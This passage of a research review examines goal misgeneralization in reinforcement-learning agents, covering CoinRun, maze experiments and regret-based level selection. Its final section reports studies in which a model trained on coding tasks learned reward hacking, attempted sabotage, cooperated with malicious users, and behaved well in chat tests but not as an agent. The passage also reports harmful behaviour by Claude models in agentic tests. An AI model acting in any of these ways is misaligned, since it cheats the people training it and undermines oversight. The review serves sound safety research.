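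Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever α and β are. Because the policy sees the whole level, a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the deployment levels. With ε at 0.02, it loses at most 0.02 of the return in deployment, whereas the policy in the earlier example lost more than 0.8.

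Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must have a worst-case regret within ε of the smallest possible.

The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy goal is or which levels are distinguishing, but the guarantee does require that training can reach those levels and that the reward is correct there. The reward is correct in CoinRun because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. In a practical task, the designers may not have thought about rare situations, so the reward could be wrong in the distinguishing levels. The adversary must also find the levels with the largest regret. If it falls short of the largest regret by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

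The simple version of the theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the level. Suppose two levels look identical at the start, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. An agent with only one chance to choose can do no better than pick at random, which leaves an expected regret of 0.5 in each. Once the agent's worst-case regret is 0.5, minimizing worst-case regret doesn't require it to reduce a regret of 0.5 on levels with misplaced cheese. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem. After the agent reaches the lowest possible bound, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. CoinRun is outside the simple version because its scrolling view often hides the coin.

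Minimizing regret also works better than preparing for the levels with the lowest scores. An adversary that looks for low scores can pick unsolvable levels, from which the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of its collection at most values of α, compared with 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

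### Replaying and editing high-regret levels

A real program can't check every possible level, so researchers approximate the adversary by keeping a collection of difficult ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, introduced a method of this kind called robust prioritized level replay (PLR). It alternates at random between two activities:

- It generates new levels, lets the agent play them without learning, estimates the regret on each, and keeps those with the highest estimates.
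- It replays levels from the collection, favouring those with high regret, and updates both the policy and the estimates.

Jiang and colleagues proved that learning from the new random levels as well weakens the guarantee on worst-case regret, because the agent can give up some performance on the worst levels to do better on the random ones. If a share p of training comes from high-regret levels and the rest from random ones, worst-case regret can exceed the lowest achievable value by up to 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With half of training on random levels and returns between 0 and 1, the excess could be 1, so there would be no guarantee.

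Even the stronger guarantee holds only at an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the level selection could do better by changing alone, and training may never reach one.

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to levels after replaying them and keeps the edited versions that have high regret, so it can turn one useful level into many similar ones. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse but could not move the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

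Both methods require the best achievable return on each level, so the researchers compared two ways of getting it. One used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. The other calculated the true maximum with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible in a small maze but rarely in a more complicated task. In both cases, they subtracted the agent's latest average return to estimate the regret.

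### Thresholds in three maze games

The three games resemble Langosco and colleagues' altered Procgen mazes, but each level is a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the network receives the contents of each square directly instead of a picture.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
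| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

These labels are approximate, since randomly placed cheese can land in the corner or behind walls. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others on only distinguishing levels. They trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, then tested it on 256 distinguishing levels.

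These shares correspond to very different amounts of evidence. Each round ran 256 copies of the game for 128 steps, so 200 million steps make about 6,100 rounds. If every copy got a new level each round, training would draw about 1.56 million random levels. At a share of 1%, about 15,600 of them would come from the distinguishing generator, or two or three per round. At 0.001%, only about 16 would in the whole run.

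The table gives the approximate share at which agents learned the intended goal.

| Training method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| ACCEL, regret estimated from past scores | 1% or less | Less than 1% | Worse than random sampling |
| ACCEL, exact maximum return | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Random sampling still produced capable agents when distinguishing levels were rarer than its threshold. These agents scored well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried extra keys. Their low scores there were therefore mainly due to pursuing the wrong goal, rather than a lack of capability.

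In Cheese in the Corner, PLR and ACCEL both taught the intended goal when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%, with either way of finding the maximum return. Some combinations also worked at lower shares. PLR with regret estimated from past scores was the least robust of the four combinations overall. PLR can only replay distinguishing levels that random sampling has already produced, so it has few to replay when they are very rare.

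ACCEL with the exact maximum return worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. At 0.001%, by the same calculation as for random sampling, only about 16 of the new levels it generated in Cheese in the Corner would have been distinguishing ones. It could then fill its collection with edited copies of them. This result shows that a few distinguishing levels can be enough when a training method finds and repeats them, but most designers won't know the exact maximum return.

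The selection methods took about twice as long to run, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games, because they played extra levels to estimate regret. PPO learned from the same number of steps under every method.

An agent can also score well on average but fail in isolated cases. To look for such failures in Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the walls and the mouse's starting place and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with more advanced methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some agents did badly at individual positions.

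### Why regret estimates failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it estimated regret from past scores, because its level-selection rule could not identify the levels the agent needed.

For example, a level might have ten keys and three chests, with a best route that earns 2.9 points. An agent that spends its time collecting keys usually opens one chest and has never opened more. Its highest past return and its latest average are both about 1, so the estimated regret is close to zero, although the true regret is about 1.9. The level therefore looks mastered, and the program drops it from the collection.

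The estimate works better on ordinary levels, where ten chests are scattered and the agent sometimes opens several by luck. A lucky attempt raises the highest past return and therefore the estimated regret, so the program can favour ordinary levels over distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, with this estimate, neither PLR nor ACCEL raised the share of distinguishing levels in this game. They suggest that the bias harmed ACCEL more because ACCEL had more freedom to change its collection of levels.

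The exact calculation avoids this problem. It compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level, using the shortest path between each pair of objects. With this calculation, ACCEL learned the intended goal even at the lowest share of distinguishing levels, so the poor estimates account for its earlier failure.

### Longer training and edits that move the cheese

If ordinary training fails because it stops too early, more training should help. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training, agents trained with random sampling still misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should bring the policy closer to the best average and so reduce ε. It also fits Elliott and colleagues' account, in which a more complex policy can replace a proxy goal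 after enough experience.

At lower shares of distinguishing levels, extra training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, random sampling still performed worse than most of the level-selection methods had after 200 million.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried ACCEL with other kinds of edits. When edits could move the cheese to a random place regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in training, agents learned the intended goal even when that share was zero. In Keys and Chests, the corresponding edit could swap which objects were scarce. With this edit, ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels, even using the regret estimate that had previously failed.

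This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because the edits supplied distinguishing levels that the original generator never produced. A designer still has to include edits that can create such levels. In CoinRun, an editor that could change platforms and enemies but not the coin's position would never produce distinguishing levels.

### Why CoinRun's 2% doesn't carry over to other games

The 2% result in CoinRun falls between the thresholds for random sampling in the maze games, but the studies measured different things. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but some failures remained. CoinRun's threshold might be higher than 2% by the standard of the maze experiments.

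The number of distinguishing levels doesn't explain the difference either. The CoinRun agents had about 2,000 training levels with a moved coin and learned mainly to seek the coin. With a 1% share of distinguishing levels, the Cheese in the Corner agents would have had more than seven times as many, and they still went to the corner.

The maze agents needed a larger share of distinguishing levels than the CoinRun agents to abandon the proxy goal, even though following it probably loses more reward in the maze at the same share. A CoinRun agent that runs right hits about half of the moved coins by accident, whereas a mouse heading for the corner probably misses most of the misplaced cheese. The accidental hits may have helped the CoinRun agents by giving them rewards to learn from, but no experiment has tested this.

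The location of the cheese in the distinguishing levels also matters. In one experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the size of the square region around the corner where the cheese could appear in those levels. Random sampling produced low scores at every size, while the selection methods sometimes corrected the goal even though the cheese never appeared outside that region during training.

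Cheese on a Dish gives the clearest evidence against a universal percentage, because the threshold there changed while the levels stayed the same. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. In the main experiment, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. When only one grid marked the dish, agents trained by random sampling were fairly resistant to learning to pursue the dish, even when distinguishing levels were a small share of training. Adding more copies of the dish grid made them much more likely to pursue it.

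Brown and Young link a similar effect in their maze agents to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses learning about others. If the dish predicts nearly all the reward, training on ordinary levels does little to teach the agent about the cheese. The selection methods did about equally well regardless of how many grids marked the dish, because the extra copies did not stop them from identifying levels where the agent missed the cheese.

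## What the experiments imply about diversity and learned goals

The experiments suggest that training on many different levels teaches an agent to handle new ones, but that it favors the intended goal over likely proxy goals only if pursuing the proxies earns less reward in some of those levels. Langosco and colleagues drew the second conclusion from CoinRun, where varied layouts had not been enough, and wrote that "diversity of a different sort is needed". The evidence comes from small networks playing simple games, and researchers tested the two claims separately.

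### Number of levels and distinguishing levels

The number of levels and the share of distinguishing levels are separate variables, and the table shows which combinations researchers have tried in CoinRun.

| Training levels | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere in some levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds or a few thousand | Many agents trained, but tested only with the coin at the end | No experiment found |
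| 100,000 or more | Agents ran past moved coins | Agents mostly sought the coin |

A search found no study that varied both the number of levels and the share of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried many shares in their mazes, but they kept generating new levels, so the number of levels was always practically unlimited.

Other Procgen games partly fill the empty cell. In ordinary Maze the cheese can be in many places, so most of the standard 200 training levels distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". But researchers usually recorded only whether those agents reached the cheese, not where they went when they didn't reach it.

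The missing combination matters because the two variables could interact. Suppose an agent trains on 500 levels and the coin is moved in 2% of them, which is 10 levels. If the agent made about 37,000 attempts at levels with a moved coin, as estimated earlier, it would play each of the 10 about 3,700 times, compared with about 18 times each if there were 2,000 such levels. It could memorize what to do against those 10 backgrounds and keep running right everywhere else.

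If that happened, the agent would earn full reward in training and still run past the coin in a new level. Preventing this would then require enough different distinguishing levels, as well as a large enough share of them in training. The maze results are compatible with this, since the most successful method there started from very few distinguishing levels but could edit them to make many variants.

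### Why more levels can't favour the coin

With a million more levels that put the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that runs right would still earn as much reward as one that seeks the coin. Similarly, the formula from Elliott and colleagues implies that their idealized learner will never abandon the simpler goal, however many attempts it makes, if pursuing that goal loses no reward.

Training on more levels can still make an agent better at pursuing the proxy goal. In Hilton and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on 100 levels completed 63% of new levels, and agents trained on 100,000 completed 99%. If both kinds of agent went right, and those that reached the end missed a moved coin 45% of the time, the first would reach the end without the coin in about 28% of altered levels and the second in about 45%. Goal misgeneralization would become more common even though the learned goal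 was the same, because fewer agents would die on the way.

In CoinRun, skilfully pursuing the wrong goal does no more harm than getting stuck, since both score zero. Shah and colleagues describe a worse case in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner skilfully and scored far below random play, even though it could observe the penalties. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost far fewer points.

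For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that methods that make capabilities more robust without correcting the goal could worsen outcomes.

### Whether variety could make the coin easier to learn

When the coin is always at the end of the level, the reward can't favour seeking the coin over seeking the end, but variety in the levels might still affect which goal is easier to learn. Platforms, hazards and backgrounds change from level to level while the coin always looks the same, so an agent trained on enough variety might learn to rely on the coin. The diversity hypothesis gives this idea some support, because networks trained on more levels had more features that matched objects in the game.

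The experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek somewhat support this objection. The textured backgrounds of the mazes did not affect the reward, but they seem to have influenced which colour the agents relied on. Variation that leaves every goal equally rewarded can therefore change what agents learn.

The CoinRun results are less encouraging. DeepMind trained agents on a pool of almost 100 million levels, and they still ran past the coin. The network that Hilton and colleagues examined could detect coins but ignored them, so a cue that is easy to see doesn't necessarily become a goal. Going right may also be an unusually hard goal to displace. More varied scenery might make the end wall harder to recognize, but an agent can go right without recognizing any landmark.

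Diverse training environments could even make an agent more likely to learn a proxy goal. Elliott and colleagues consider an agent trained in a large set of diverse environments, where the best policy would recognize each one and act accordingly. A general habit such as acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, so the agent could learn the habit even if it earned less reward. They derive this possibility from their theory and do not test it. The agents in Keys and Chests, which gathered more keys than they could use, did something similar on a small scale.

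A direct test would keep the coin at the right-hand end throughout training. In one series of agents, each would train on more levels than the last, and in another, each would train on more varied artwork. The researcher would then move the coin and compare how often each agent touched visible and invisible coins. If the difference grew with variety, the coin would be a stronger cue for agents trained on more variety.

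The test would need many agents for each setting, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the random seed alone could change an agent's preference. Hilton and colleagues trained a network on randomly generated artwork, but they were studying its features and did not report whether it sought misplaced coins.

### The case for a few well-chosen levels

An optimistic reading is that designers need only a small amount of the right variety. Moving 2% of the coins corrected most of the behaviour in CoinRun, and DeepMind's agents, trained with coins near the end of a level, learned to collect them everywhere.

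Another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows that the correction can be simple. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that hits it, but the agent earns nothing for picking up a shield.

Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were nearly always useful. They then tested the agents for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples.

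Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters. They behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as a random player. A designer could have tried longer episodes without suspecting that the agent had come to value shields.

The regret-based methods in the maze games require even less foresight. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this approach to improve as AI does, because more capable systems should be better at finding or building such levels.

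### What designers would have to know

The case for doubt is that the CoinRun researchers already knew which feature to vary, and correcting one proxy goal can leave another in place. Suppose they had instead mirrored some of the levels, so that the character started on the right and the coin was at the left end. An agent that always ran right would fail there, so the mirrored levels would distinguish "go right" from "get the coin". But an agent that ran to the wall furthest from its starting point would get every coin in training and still miss one on a ledge.

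Outside games, there is no obvious limit to the features that stay the same during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants and tries to persuade her to go. To prevent this by varying the training data, its designers would have had to include a pandemic or something like it. Shah and colleagues think a core difficulty with diversifying training data is anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity.

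Designers must also be able to reward the right behaviour in the unusual cases, as the guarantee for regret-based training requires.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives an example in which developers can't check an AI's answer. The AI reports on the weather using measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers also want to ask it whether the sun was shining, but they have no record of sunshine, so they can't directly reward an honest answer over one that merely sounds right to them.

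The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The proof does not show how often such training would fail in practice.

Shah and colleagues also discuss an alternative that doesn't require knowing the proxy goal. A system could keep several policies that all fit the training data and ask a person when the policies choose different actions. It might ask too often to be useful. And if every policy had learned to go right, they would all run past the coin, and the system wouldn't ask.

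These difficulties limit the remedy to tasks where training can include the unusual situations and the designers can tell good behaviour from bad in those situations. They give no reason to doubt the results in the games.

### How many fixed features lead to the wrong goal

How much this matters depends on how often a feature that never changes in training produces the wrong goal. The existing demonstrations provide little evidence about that, because researchers designed many of them to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues therefore called for systematic work, such as estimating what fraction of "fixed" training features lead to goal misgeneralization when they vary at test time. The later maze studies don't supply this estimate, because their designers chose a few features in advance, such as the position of the cheese or the colour of a line.

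In CoinRun, a researcher could list everything that stays the same in training, including the coin's position, the character's starting side and the image used for each object. The researcher could then change one feature at a time and record whether the agent still got the coin, failed through incompetence or capably went somewhere else. The number of features found to affect the agent's behavior would depend on how the researcher divided them up, since the coin's horizontal and vertical positions, for example, could count as one feature or two. Even a rough number would help designers judge whether they need to vary a handful of features or too many to manage.

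### Language models trained in many environments

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the coin experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, one way a much larger, general-purpose AI model could acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. They list diversifying the training environment among several potentially promising research directions, but describe alignment as an open scientific problem.

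The paper's summary states that the agent went to the coin's original location, but the test with the permeable end wall suggests that the agent had no particular destination.

The game agents differ from language models in ways that could change the results. They were small networks that started with random weights and learned only from pixels and reward. A language model has already learned from text what a coin is before anyone trains it to act in an environment, and its developers can tell it the goal. With the instruction "get the coin, wherever it is", they can distinguish the coin from the right-hand end without changing the levels.

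Instructions don't always stop a model from picking up an unintended habit from its examples, though. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown variables. They stated in the prompt that the computer gives the answer once it has the value of every variable. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question. This was a test of prompting with no reinforcement learning, and Gopher was far weaker than current models.

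A more recent experiment suggests that prior knowledge can also give an agent proxy goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent whose prompt stated its goal moved through small grid worlds. It succeeded every time it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal. But useless objects that looked like goals also influenced it systematically. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions. The agents in Keys and Chests learned to value keys from their training mazes, whereas this agent may have had the association before it entered the grid worlds.

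Studies of how varied training affects language-model agents often measure success without testing which goal the agents learned. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examined which training environments best prepared agents for unfamiliar domains. Environments with richer information and more complex planning did better, while realism mattered less. Adding small amounts of irrelevant content to the agent's observations also helped. This resembles adding CoinRun levels that have new scenery but keep the coin in its usual place. It can make an agent more capable without showing what the agent would do if its goal and a proxy required different actions.

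The closest parallel to moving the coin comes from safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments. According to their 2025 abstract, which thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users. After safety training on chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More diverse safety training was one of three effective remedies.

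Here the chat format was like the coin's fixed position, and training beyond that format improved behaviour. But the bad behaviour began with reward misspecification, because the model could earn the reward by cheating. The abstract also lists several kinds of misconduct without identifying a common proxy goal behind them.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation on its *Alignment Science Blog* for harmful behaviour by its Claude models in tests where they acted as agents. The vast majority of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary chats without agentic tool use. Anthropic now thinks that gaps in this training largely caused the harmful behaviour. Unlike a CoinRun agent, the model had earlier training on text, and Anthropic thinks it reverted to tendencies from that training.

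A closer test would train copies of one language model with the same instruction, in environments that differ in how often a proxy goal fails. Researchers would then record which goal each copy pursued in new environments, separately from whether it was competent there. They would also have to account for the order of training, since leading models are trained in several stages and Brown and Young found that goals from an early stage can persist. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could retrain their small agents hundreds of times to see how much depended on chance, but they consider such experiments infeasible for the largest models.
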